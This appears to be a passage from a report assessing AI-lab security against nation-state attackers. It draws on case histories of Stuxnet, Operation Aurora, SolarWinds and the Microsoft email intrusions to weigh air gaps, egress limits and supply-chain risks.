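VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet in June 2010, and by August Symantec had found that it reprogrammed industrial controllers. Iran's nuclear chief said that his own people had caught it in time. Langner doubts that they looked hard. He writes that anyone who examined the traffic between an infected monitoring computer and a controller would have noticed something wrong within hours, and that a member of Iran's computer emergency team told him the team had run no tests of its own in 2010. Natanz was isolated, which is only one of the things that RAND's SL5 requires, but its defenders seem to have done little to catch an intruder who got past the isolation.

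### The agent and the bill

Journalists have since reported that a human agent worked inside the plant, but they disagree about who it was. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the American and Israeli services asked Dutch intelligence for help in 2004. In this account, the Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic and supplied data for developing the program. NL Times reports that he carried the program in on a USB stick around September 2007.

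In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, for which Modderkolk writes, named a different man, Erik van Sabben. He was a Dutch engineer who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife, and he died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware...*, one of the newspaper's sources said that the malware was on a water pump he installed. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Cyber Daily reports that the newspaper spoke to 43 people, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, who would not confirm details.

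The same journalist worked on both stories, so they do not corroborate each other. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) is better evidence of a Dutch role. It quotes a newspaper report that Dutch intelligence had run an operation to sabotage Iran's weapons industry and had just recalled an agent. That report appeared two years before anyone identified Stuxnet. A Dutch-run agent is therefore fairly likely, but his identity and method remain uncertain.

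The cost is less certain still. One of *de Volkskrant*'s sources said Hayden had put it at $1 billion to $2 billion. SecurityWeek reports that two well-known malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted that figure, and Graham Cluley's *Stuxnet* calls it hard to take seriously without knowing how it was calculated. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers worked for six months, besides testers and managers. That estimate leaves out the spying and any test site. Langner is confident that the attackers rehearsed on a working copy of an Iranian cascade filled with real uranium gas. Even if the billion-dollar figure is wrong, Stuxnet looks much more like RAND's OC5, a priority operation, than like OC4.

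### Breaking machines and stealing files

Stuxnet shows that a state can get a small program into an isolated network and do damage there. Its makers could not expect the controllers' computers to reach the internet, so they built in everything the program needed to work without further contact. Someone stealing a model's weights from such a network would have to move terabytes out, which could take months over a restricted connection. Partial success is also more useful in sabotage than in theft. Stuxnet hurt Iran by breaking a tenth of the centrifuges, but a tenth of a model's weights would not give a thief a working model.

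An agent trusted to bring a laptop in might also carry a disk out. He would still need a machine that let him copy the weights onto the disk, and Stuxnet offers no example of that.

Some information did leave Natanz, though. The attackers knew which frequency converters to look for, a detail Iran had not declared to the IAEA. They also knew how the plant's pressure controllers worked, in such detail that Langner joked they might know the local head of engineering's favorite pizza toppings. People can carry facts like these out of a facility as easily as algorithmic secrets, and an air gap does little to stop them.

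The closest parallel to Stuxnet at an AI lab is tampering with training or code. Like Stuxnet's makers, an attacker would need inside knowledge, a realistic place to rehearse, and enough restraint to make the damage look like ordinary faults. Fast16, an older program, resembles such tampering even more closely than Stuxnet does. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk published an analysis of it in April 2026. As quoted in Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), they say that it alters high-precision calculation software in memory "to tamper with results". SecurityWeek reports that its targets appear to have been tools for civil engineering and physical simulation. According to Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and the attackers used it against Iran years before Stuxnet.

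A lab relies on calculations too. If its software gave slightly wrong results during a model's training or testing, the lab might release a flawed model without knowing it. Fast16's code is good evidence that a state wanted to corrupt calculations in this way, but weaker evidence of how well the sabotage worked.

### What the air gap was worth

Langner is scathing about people who still recommend air gaps as the remedy for attacks like Stuxnet. He thinks isolation is good but insufficient, because filtering network traffic does not stop a contractor who walks up to a machine and plugs something in. New equipment can also carry an attack past an air gap. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish frequency converters at Natanz's pilot plant.

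The air gap made the attack harder, but it explains only part of the cost, even though the usual reply is that it forced two states to spend years on one target. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers would have wanted to hide it, and to test it on real centrifuges, even if Natanz had been online.

The air gap also reduced the attackers' control over the program. Langner writes that they could not stop it once it was on a controller. Symantec thought they may have had to let it copy itself to find the right computer, and by late September 2010 it had spread to about 100,000 machines, some 40 percent of them outside Iran. That spread exposed the operation, though only after nearly three years of attacks. Even a two-year delay, the time between the first known development work and the first known release, would make an air gap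 valuable to an AI lab, because the stolen model would probably be out of date by then.

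## The 2009 break-in at Google known as Operation Aurora

The hackers behind Operation Aurora copied source code from Google, a theft much closer to what AI labs fear than Stuxnet's sabotage of machines. Google disclosed the theft on January 12, 2010, in *A new approach to China*, a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. He wrote that in mid-December the company had detected a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" from China and had lost intellectual property to it. He also announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant leaving the country.

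Drummond did not accuse the Chinese government of the attack, and Villeneuve (2010) wrote the next day in *Google's New Approach* that the government's role was unclear. Google has since called Aurora a nation-state attack in *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, which promotes a 2022 documentary series.

### From a link to the source code

The antivirus company McAfee named the operation and reconstructed the attack. According to CRN's *RSA*, which covers a talk by two McAfee executives, victims received a link by email or instant message from a seemingly trustworthy sender. The link led to a website in Taiwan that exploited a zero-day in Internet Explorer and installed a program that let the attackers control the computer.

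The break-in at Google began when one employee clicked on such a link in an instant message, according to an unnamed source in a *New York Times* story summarized in *Google Password System Hit in Cyber-attack, Report Says* (Prince, 2010). The attackers then targeted the computers of Google's developers, and from there they reached the servers that held the code. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, said that across the victim companies the attackers singled out a small number of employees who controlled the code systems (siliconindia, *Google China hackers stole source code*, 2010).

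Google kept its code in Perforce. The trade magazine CIO cites a paper by a Google employee that says 8,000 engineers had access to a Perforce server with about 600 gigabytes of data. McAfee examined the product and found serious flaws, such as sending passwords over the network unencrypted. CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in a later catalog of attacks, concludes that the hackers most likely exploited those flaws. But Perforce (2010) said that McAfee had not determined that the flaws played any part in the break-in, and that McAfee had tested a trial version that comes with its security turned off.

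Perforce had a product to defend, but Alex Stamos, a security consultant who did not work for the company, also thought the flaws were beside the point. He told CIO that the hackers did not need to break into the code system because they controlled engineers' computers that already had access to it. He was more troubled by how much the hackers could get from a few machines, since most engineers had access to far more than they needed.

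### What the attackers reached

According to the *Times*, the stolen code included Gaia, the program that lets people log in once and use all of Google's services. The Independent's *Google cyberattack 'hit password system'* (2010) adds that the intruders do not appear to have taken users' passwords. It also reports that outside experts saw a possibility, perhaps a faint one, that the intruders would find weaknesses in the code that Google had missed. Google would not comment beyond its January post, which does not identify the stolen property.

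Google wrote in the post that it believed a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but not the contents of messages. Google also found that outsiders had routinely been reading the mail of dozens of other advocates for human rights in China. It attributed this to phishing or malware on the users' computers rather than a breach at Google.

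In 2013, current and former American officials described a third target, a database with years of information about court orders for surveillance of Gmail users. The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013) reports that the attackers apparently wanted to find out which Chinese agents the United States was watching. It is unclear how much they learned. Schwartz's *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (2013) reports one former official's warning that the operation might have been a ruse to feed American intelligence false information.

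Microsoft's David Aucsmith gave a similar account of an attempt on his company at about the same time. He said the attackers were looking for accounts under wiretap orders, since breaking into a company that receives such orders is presumably easier than breaking into the FBI. He also said they failed. If so, one large company withstood the campaign that got into Google, though the only evidence is a Microsoft official's statement.

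Google counted at least twenty other companies among the targets, in fields from finance to chemicals. Schwartz gives a reported total of at least 34, among them Yahoo, Morgan Stanley, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the security company Symantec. eWeek reported that Kurtz thought the hackers had breached at least 30 companies and perhaps 100. Wikipedia's *Operation Aurora* names only Adobe, Akamai, Juniper and Rackspace as having publicly confirmed that they were targets.

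### Did anyone modify Google's code?

The third item on Aschenbrenner's list in Situational Awareness is "modify Google source code." The list covers what attackers "have been able to" do, which strictly means only that they had the ability. But most readers will assume that somebody changed Google's code, because the list also includes things attackers certainly did, such as taking the US government's security clearance files.

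The claim probably goes back to McAfee. McAfee's Kurtz said that once attackers were inside a company's code system, they could copy, alter or add code unchecked. CIO wrote that criminals with such access "could alter software products", for instance by planting a hidden way in. Both statements are about what the access allowed. Google has acknowledged theft, and neither Kurtz nor the *Times*'s source described an alteration.

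Even the attackers' ability to change the code is less certain than Kurtz made it sound, because someone who can read code can't always change it. A 2014 article by two Google employees describes an internal tool that requires reviewers to approve a change before an engineer can submit it. If Google enforced a similar rule in 2009, an intruder posing as one engineer would have needed a second account to approve the change, or a change that looked harmless to reviewers. But Kurtz also complained that most companies kept few records of activity in their code systems, and without good records a small change would be hard to find. The evidence supports the narrower claim that attackers copied Google's source code and may have been able to change it.

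Aurora is good evidence that a state can steal algorithmic secrets an AI lab has written down in code, but it doesn't show that a state can sabotage the lab by secretly rewriting its training software.

### Rebuilding the network

Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* describes the first response. Google's security staff outgrew a conference room, took over an entire building, and pulled hard drives from all over the campus to examine. They finally got the intruders out by removing every employee from the network and resetting all passwords.

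The longer project, BeyondCorp, began in 2010. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares an ordinary company network to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can move about freely. Google decided to treat its internal network as no safer than the public internet, so an employee in a Google office had to pass the same checks as one in a coffee shop.

When an engineer opens the code review tool, the request goes to a gateway, and the laptop presents a digital certificate that identifies it as a machine Google manages. The engineer then logs in with a password and a second proof of identity. On every request, the system checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group and that the laptop is in good standing. It can also assign a lower trust level to a laptop that lacks recent security updates, and the user may then lose access to sensitive tools.

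These checks address a weakness that DasSarma described to 80,000 Hours. She said attackers don't need to fool the people with the most access, because they can get in through someone in operations, or even a guard whose device uses the company wifi. Under BeyondCorp, the guard's device would not give them access to the source code.

But BeyondCorp would have been less useful against Aurora. The attackers went after people whose jobs gave them access to code. Malware that controls an engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to log in and then make requests that pass every check. Ideally, engineers could open only the code they need, and Stamos's complaint was that they could open more. BeyondCorp makes such limits easier to enforce, but somebody still has to set them, and they slow people down.

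The change was also slow. Before moving a computer to the new network, Google ran a simulator on it for 30 days to see what the new rules would block. If more than 99.99 percent of the traffic would have passed, the simulator enforced the rules for another 30 days as a trial. The migration was still unfinished at the end of 2014. Google now says in *A new approach to enterprise security* that most of its employees use BeyondCorp every day.

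### Keys and a threat team

Google also gave its employees security keys, small devices used with a password to log in. A key responds only to the website where its owner registered it, so a fake login page can't get a response that works on the real site. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, studied a two-year deployment that started inside Google and found that the keys improved both security and user satisfaction.

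Google made the keys mandatory in early 2017. In July 2018 it told a security journalist that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since then, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Google* (2018) reports. This is the clearest result Google has published, but it covers about a year and a half and one kind of attack. Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) quotes the company's more careful wording, "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". The keys would not have stopped the click that began Aurora, because the attackers took over a computer through its browser without needing anyone to type in a password.

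The Threat Analysis Group, which Google formed after Aurora, tracks hackers, including those who work for governments, and their methods. It keeps a searchable index of malicious software, built like a private copy of Google Search. Other specialists look for zero-days, and another team tests Google's defenses by trying to break in. The testers once handed out USB-powered plasma globes loaded with malware. After an employee plugged one in, they worked their way into the project for Google Glass, the company's computerized eyeglasses. Their rules forbid bribing, threatening or chloroforming guards, similar to the limits on hired testers that Ladish described. Google says its whole effort since Aurora has taken billions of dollars and thousands of experts.

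### A second state gets in

North Korean hackers got into Google during a campaign that came to light in January 2021. They posed as security researchers, befriended real ones online, and invited them to look at a website. SecurityWeek reported that several researchers' computers were infected after they followed a Twitter link to the hackers' blog. Chronicle's *Meet Google's Detection and Response Team in HACKING GOOGLE* says Google was among the victims, and Android Authority reports that two Google computers were affected.

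More than ten years and billions of dollars after Aurora, North Korea got into Google by much the same route, a link from a seemingly trustworthy person to a website that attacked the visitor's computer. This time, Google's responders contained the intrusion, and neither Chronicle nor Android Authority mentions any stolen code. A hardened network should work this way, because it is designed to protect the assets even when some attackers get in. But both accounts draw on Google's own documentary, and Chronicle is a Google business. The North Koreans may also have put less effort into Google than Aurora's hackers did.

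### "Even Google fell"

In 2009, thousands of engineers could open Google's code server, and Google trusted machines for being on its network. Google had plenty of money and excellent engineers, but D(Google) depends on how well it protected the code, and was much lower than the company's reputation suggests. This weakens the argument people usually draw from Aurora, that if Google could not keep a state out, an AI lab has no chance.

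The attackers' effort was probably modest too, at least for a state. They spread it over dozens of companies, which looks more like RAND's OC4, the standard operations of leading state services, than a priority operation. Schwartz quotes Symantec's 2012 finding that the same group had a "seemingly" unlimited supply of zero-days, so it could have tried much harder. A state that made a lab its priority would put more effort into attacking it than this group put into attacking Google.

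Aurora is therefore strong evidence that a lab with defenses no better than Google's in 2009 could not resist a nation-state attacker. It provides little evidence about whether a company that did its utmost could resist, because Google later made large improvements that it could have made earlier.

### Whether Google learned

Google changed how its whole network operates in response to the break-in, and the improvement has been measured for the kind of phishing that security keys prevent. It's harder to tell whether a determined state would now fail. Gigamon's *Deep Dive into the Attacks That Generated ZT and BeyondCorp* (2020) calls Aurora "the first and last time" that Google had disclosed an extensive compromise by an outside attacker. The lack of later disclosures could mean that Google has become very hard to break into, or that it missed a later theft or kept quiet about it.

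Suppose the chance that a state extensively compromised Google again between 2010 and 2020 was 50 percent, and that such a compromise would have become public 30 percent of the time. After ten years without news of one, the chance that it happened falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41 percent.

If 90 percent of such compromises became public, it would fall to about 9 percent. The lower disclosure rate seems closer to the truth for companies in general, since few of Aurora's victims confirmed anything. Undetected operations are hard to count in every case of this kind. Google was unusually open, yet even its January 2010 post left out the surveillance database. The silence is not evidence that spies are inside, either, since a secure company would have nothing to announce.

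The defenses Google built after Aurora don't automatically protect everything it owns. They mainly target outsiders, and an employee later stole AI trade secrets. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, might have the best security of any lab because it could use Google's infrastructure. Yet he noted that DeepMind rated its protection of model weights at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 would give it some chance against a priority operation by a top state.

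## The SolarWinds software update compromise

After Aurora, Google stopped trusting computers merely for being on its own network. But a company still has to trust the software it installs, and in 2020 Russian hackers exploited that trust. They hid a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in an update to Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks. SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, released the update without knowing the backdoor was there. The following April, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, as the culprit and said that American intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgment.

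### Tampering with the build

SolarWinds' chief executive said the hackers were in the company's networks as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. It is still uncertain how they first got in. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that, according to SolarWinds, the hackers broke into its development environment, the computers on which it makes its software, on September 4, 2019.

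In testimony printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2022), Kevin Mandia, who ran the security company FireEye, said the hackers did a dry run in October 2019, adding harmless code to Orion to check that it would come through in the finished product. He guessed that they had started with the organizations they wanted to spy on, listed five to ten companies that supplied them, and worked out which of those suppliers they could break into.

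Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build server turns it into the program that customers install. The hackers tampered with this last step. SolarWinds hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the hackers used. They probably finished it on February 20, 2020. Every second, the tool checked whether the server had started a build. If the build was for Orion, the tool confirmed that one source file was the version the hackers expected, replaced it with a copy containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished.

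A programmer who opened the file afterward would have seen nothing wrong. The hackers also suppressed warnings their code might trigger during the build, and took care to keep the build from failing, since SolarWinds would have investigated.

SolarWinds then signed the update. A digital signature lets a customer's computer confirm that a file comes from the company that signed it and hasn't changed since. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the agency that helps defend US civilian government networks, the signature on the backdoored file was genuine. Because SolarWinds signed the backdoor itself, the SVR didn't need stolen certificates like those Stuxnet's makers used to pass off their drivers as legitimate.

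### From 18,000 customers to about 100 victims

SolarWinds released the infected versions of Orion between March and June 2020. Customers who followed the standard advice and installed updates promptly gave the hackers a way in. Orion was also a good program to hide in because administrators commonly gave it broad privileges on the systems it monitored.

Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for 11 days, so that anyone who noticed odd traffic would be less likely to connect it with the update. Mandia said it also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. It then looked up an internet address unique to each victim, in traffic that resembled Orion's own. If the victim interested the hackers, their reply directed the backdoor to another server, from which they could give it commands. George Kurtz, who had worked on Aurora at McAfee and by then ran CrowdStrike, told the Senate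 committee that the hackers controlled each victim's backdoor from different internet addresses. This made it harder for investigators to connect the break-ins.

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, who led the government's response, said that roughly 18,000 organizations had downloaded the update. The hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, many of them in technology. That comes to

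109 / 18,000 ≈ 0.6 percent.

A month earlier, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021) had counted fewer than ten agencies and described the operation as intelligence gathering. (ODNI is the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies.)

The true share could be higher, since Neuberger thought investigators might find more victims, or lower, since the hackers did not use Orion to reach every victim. Senators cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 30 percent of the victims had no connection to SolarWinds. CISA found that in some cases the hackers had guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator accounts.

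The figure of 18,000 reflects the scale of the cleanup better than the scale of the theft, because every organization with the infected update had to find out whether the hackers had used it. techpartner.news' *SolarWinds hackers could have been waylaid by simple countermeasure* reports costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The figure also indicates the potential for sabotage, since the SVR could have used the same access to disrupt thousands of networks.

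### Forging the login

The hackers targeted the system that verifies users' identities in the networks they chose. In many organizations, employees log in through their employer's own server, which checks the password and any second proof of identity. The server then signs a short digital message called a token, which cloud services such as Microsoft's email accept in place of a password.

Anyone who steals the signing key can make a valid token for any employee. According to CISA's alert, the hackers used their administrator-level access to get the key, made tokens, and presented them to cloud services to read email. Neither changing an employee's password nor using Google's security keys would have kept the hackers out, because they skipped the login.

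Kurtz said that the technique of forging tokens had already been documented in 2017. Forged tokens can leave traces. CISA advised defenders to look for tokens that lasted 24 hours, when most last one hour, or that had no matching login. Chinese hackers later forged tokens with a signing key stolen from Microsoft itself.

### What the hackers took

The hackers took thousands of US officials' emails, according to techpartner.news. Mandia said they searched for keywords and went after particular people, as if they had a list of what to collect. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) judged that they mainly wanted sensitive but unclassified communications and more suppliers to break into. The operation is therefore poor evidence that nobody could resist nation-state attackers, because that claim would have to hold for classified networks too.

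The attackers downloaded source code from Microsoft. Help Net Security's *Microsoft* reports that the code came from a "small number of repositories" and included components of Azure, the company's cloud platform, and Exchange, its email software. Microsoft found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or the systems that run its services. Brad Smith, the company's president, told senators that Microsoft's security did not depend on keeping the code secret, and that every employee had access to the code.

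Few AI labs could be so relaxed about losing their algorithmic secrets, which are valuable largely because rivals don't have them. But code that every employee can read is an easy target. Like the theft from Google in 2009, this one shows little about how well a large company can protect something it is determined to keep secret.

The attackers stole the tools FireEye's staff used to test customers' defenses with mock attacks. FireEye (2020) announced the theft on December 8 and said the tools contained no zero-days. It also released hundreds of countermeasures to help other organizations detect the tools. These countermeasures made the stolen tools less useful, but an AI lab has no similar remedy for stolen weights.

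### How FireEye found the backdoor

GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* says that FireEye detected the intrusion in November 2020. The company later told reporters that the first clue was a second phone registered to an employee's account, which the hackers could use to confirm logins. Almost 100 investigators followed every lead they had, and the earliest trace of the hackers they found was on a server running Orion. They then took apart an Orion update of 18,000 files, which Mandia called "the last place you'd look", and found the backdoor after working through more than a million lines of low-level code.

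By then the backdoor had been circulating for about nine months. Nobody else had reported it, including the government agencies and technology companies that had it on their networks. CISA told Wyden that it knew of no government or industry tool that would have caught the intrusion by detecting unusual network behavior.

The SolarWinds compromise is some of the best evidence that today's AI labs would fail to keep out nation-state attackers. FireEye's business was investigating break-ins, yet it discovered this one only after the hackers were inside. A lab is unlikely to be much better at detection. The case is weaker evidence that companies need a government's help, because here a company alerted the government. Neuberger said that American intelligence agencies largely cannot see into private networks, and that the hackers were harder to observe because they operated from inside the United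 States.

### Blocking outbound connections

Wyden worried that the hearing made the hackers sound so formidable that nobody could have done anything. He said the backdoor was basically harmless until it contacted its makers. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, confirmed that Orion did not need the internet for its regular work. A customer could therefore have used a firewall, which filters traffic between networks, to block its Orion server from connecting to the outside. The Internal Revenue Service had told Wyden that its Orion server was not connected to the internet.

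In a letter dated June 3, 2021, CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". It had seen infected networks with this setup block the malware's connection attempts and suffer no further intrusion. It added that the measure would not work against every kind of intrusion and might not be practical for some agencies.

By themselves, the networks that escaped are weak evidence that firewalls helped, because the hackers entered few of the networks they had infected. If they entered 0.6 percent of infected networks at random, the chance that any ten would all escape is 0.994^10, or about 94 percent, with or without a firewall. The backdoor's design is stronger evidence, because the backdoor needed instructions from outside the network and could not get them if every outgoing connection failed.

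The security executives at the hearing were less impressed by firewalls. Mandia said that FireEye ran more than 600 test attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. Kurtz called firewalls a speed bump. But most firewalls let a lot of traffic out, because employees need the internet. CISA was describing a complete block on a server that could work without any outside connection, so Mandia and CISA could both be right.

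A complete block would have stopped the backdoor, but if the SVR's hackers had badly wanted to get into a network, they could still have tried guessing passwords, as they did elsewhere.

Even so, the firewall evidence weakens SolarWinds as an example of a state defeating strong defenses. The NSA and the government's standards institute had advised organizations to block all traffic they did not need. Victims that let Orion contact unknown servers had not followed that advice. CISA could not tell Wyden what percentage of agencies had taken another basic measure, dividing their networks into separate sections to make it harder for an intruder to move around.

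### The case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds' security might also have been poor. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about its defenses. The complaint quoted a 2018 internal presentation in which an engineer described the company's remote access setup as "not very secure".

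A federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. No court decided whether the company had been careless, so the allegations are only suggestive. If they were accurate, the SVR got into thousands of better-defended organizations by breaking into a weaker one, which is the main attraction of a supply-chain attack.

### Applying the case to an AI lab

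A compromised software update would work well against an AI lab, because labs run outside software to train models, manage their computers and monitor their networks, and some of it needs wide access to do its job. Ramakrishna warned that hackers could tamper with many other companies' software in the same way, because SolarWinds' build process is common across the industry. Break-ins at suppliers have already affected AI companies.

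A lab could not protect itself just by reading a supplier's source code, because at SolarWinds the programmers' copy of the code looked clean. It would have to build the program itself, or have someone build it on two separate servers and compare the results. Either is feasible for a few critical programs, but much harder for the thousands of free packages that AI research uses.

Infected organizations that blocked the backdoor's connections kept the hackers from using it, so the commenter who told Ladish and Heim that anyone using such software is "guaranteed to lose" overstated the danger. Most of the others escaped because the SVR was not interested in them, and a leading AI lab could not count on such a lack of interest.

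The SVR took emails, documents and source code, and a lab keeps many of its algorithmic secrets in these kinds of files. With a forged token for one senior researcher, a thief might be able to read years of discussion about what worked and what failed. SolarWinds is a much weaker precedent for the theft of model weights, because nothing the SVR is known to have taken was close to the size of a model's weights. The thief would also have to get from the infected program to the servers that hold the weights.

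Still, the nine months before anyone found the backdoor are a useful test of egress limits. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and nine months is about 23 million seconds. To keep a two-terabyte model from leaving in that time, a lab would have to hold outgoing traffic below

16,000,000 million bits / 23 million seconds ≈ 700,000 bits per second,

or 0.7 megabits. The limit of one megabit per second that seemed safe in the earlier example would be too loose if nobody watched the traffic. In practice, a thief could hardly use the whole allowance for months without getting in the way of the lab's own work, so even a loose limit gives defenders a good chance to notice. And a server that sends nothing out, like the IRS's, would leave the thief needing another way to move the file.

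Smith said Microsoft had analyzed the work behind the SVR's operation and concluded that at least 1,000 engineers took part. That would match the staff of an OC5 operation on RAND's scale. But Microsoft was a victim and had an interest in describing the hackers as formidable. Like Aurora's hackers, the SVR spread its effort over many targets, in this case more than 100 organizations.

An operation against a single lab might also be less cautious. Mandia thought these hackers cared more about staying hidden than about completing the mission, and that they tended to disappear once detected. A state that wanted one set of weights might not mind being exposed after it had copied them.

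### One supplier, one victim

In February 2025, North Korean hackers used a supplier to reach a single target, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which makes software for storing digital currency, and altered the code that customers' browsers loaded from Safe's website. The altered code affected only Bybit's transactions. When Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, they gave the hackers control of the funds. The hackers took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days.

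Bybit required several people to approve the transfer, a standard protection against one dishonest or careless employee. This protection failed because all the approvers relied on the same website. An AI lab that requires several people to approve any copying of its weights could fail in the same way, unless the approvers check the request on systems that do not share a supplier.

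## The Microsoft email break-ins of 2021 to 2024

Chinese and Russian hackers got into Microsoft email systems in three separate operations between 2021 and 2024. The hackers got past different defenses each time, though people who say that states keep breaking into Microsoft often don't distinguish between them. In 2021 a Chinese group exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, on machines that customers ran themselves. In 2023 another Chinese group used a key stolen from Microsoft to read customers' mail in the company's cloud. A few months later, Russian hackers read the mail of Microsoft's own staff.

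### Hafnium and the servers that customers ran

Microsoft (2021) disclosed the first operation on March 2 and blamed Hafnium, its name for a group it believed worked in China for the Chinese state. The hackers combined four zero-days. One let them impersonate the Exchange server, so they needed no password. Another let them run code with full control of the machine, and the other two let them write files anywhere on it. They then installed web shells, small programs for controlling a server remotely, and exported mailboxes.

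Microsoft did not release a fix until March 2, so customers could not have installed it in time. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the first known attack to January 3, 58 days earlier. The attack did not affect customers who used Exchange Online, the version Microsoft runs in its own cloud, because that version did not have the flaws.

Once the flaws were public, other hackers rushed to use them before customers installed the fix. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) counted more than ten advanced hacking groups exploiting them and more than 5,000 affected servers by March 11. Unit 42 estimated that over 125,000 servers still lacked the fix on March 8. The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* puts the number of affected servers worldwide at over a quarter of a million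 and cites Microsoft's figure that 92 percent of customers had installed the fix by the end of March.

The fix did not remove web shells that hackers had already installed. In April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to remove one early group's web shells from hundreds of American servers whose owners had left them in place. The FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete it. The Justice Department warned that this did not fix the flaws or remove anything else the hackers had installed. After Microsoft's disclosure, the government also found further flaws in Exchange, and the NSA reported them to Microsoft rather than keeping them for its own use.

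The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (July 2021) blamed that year's Microsoft email break-ins, with high confidence, on hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. It said they had compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks before Microsoft released a fix. Greig (2026), in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, quotes a later FBI count of more than 60,000 American organizations targeted and more than 12,700 compromised, or about 21 percent. Some of the others may have installed the fix before the hackers reached them.

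### The charges against two contractors

American prosecutors have charged two Chinese men, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, over the campaign. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that Xu worked for a private company in Shanghai and took orders from the ministry's officers there. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him in April 2026 to face nine counts. *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (Cluley, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and says the police arrested the wrong man. Zhang was still at large in October 2026, when the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts.

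The allegation most relevant to an AI lab concerns a theft that began before the Exchange attacks. On about February 19, 2020, Xu allegedly told an officer that he had broken into the network of a research university in Texas. Three days later the officer told him to target the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents. If this is true, the intelligence service knew whose email it wanted within days of getting into the university's network. Researchers at AI labs also discuss unpublished work by email.

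Hafnium was much less selective, and its approach was very different from a priority operation against one target. According to the Justice Department, Chinese contractors look for vulnerable computers first, and then for information on them that they can sell to the government or to others.

The case is strong evidence that a flaw in a widely used product can expose thousands of organizations at once. It provides little evidence about how well a large company can protect its own secrets, because the hackers were attacking Microsoft's customers. A lab can't fix a flaw its supplier doesn't know about, but it can keep its weights on servers that an intruder in the mail system cannot reach.

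### The stolen signing key

The fullest account of the 2023 operation is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private experts, established in 2022 to investigate major incidents for the US government. The review attributes the operation to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group with ties to the Chinese state.

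Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a signing key that belonged to Microsoft, whereas the SolarWinds hackers had used keys that belonged to the organizations they were spying on.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and used other keys for companies and governments. A token signed with the consumer key should have worked only for consumer mail. But at customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single place to look up both kinds of key without adequately updating the software that had to tell them apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted the consumer key for government mailboxes too. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

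The hackers used it selectively. Microsoft identified 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts as victims. The hackers read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador to China, among others. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken traveled to Beijing. If those emails averaged 100 kilobytes, they came to 6 gigabytes. At the limit of one megabit per second, sending them would take about 13 hours, while sending a two-terabyte model would take six months.

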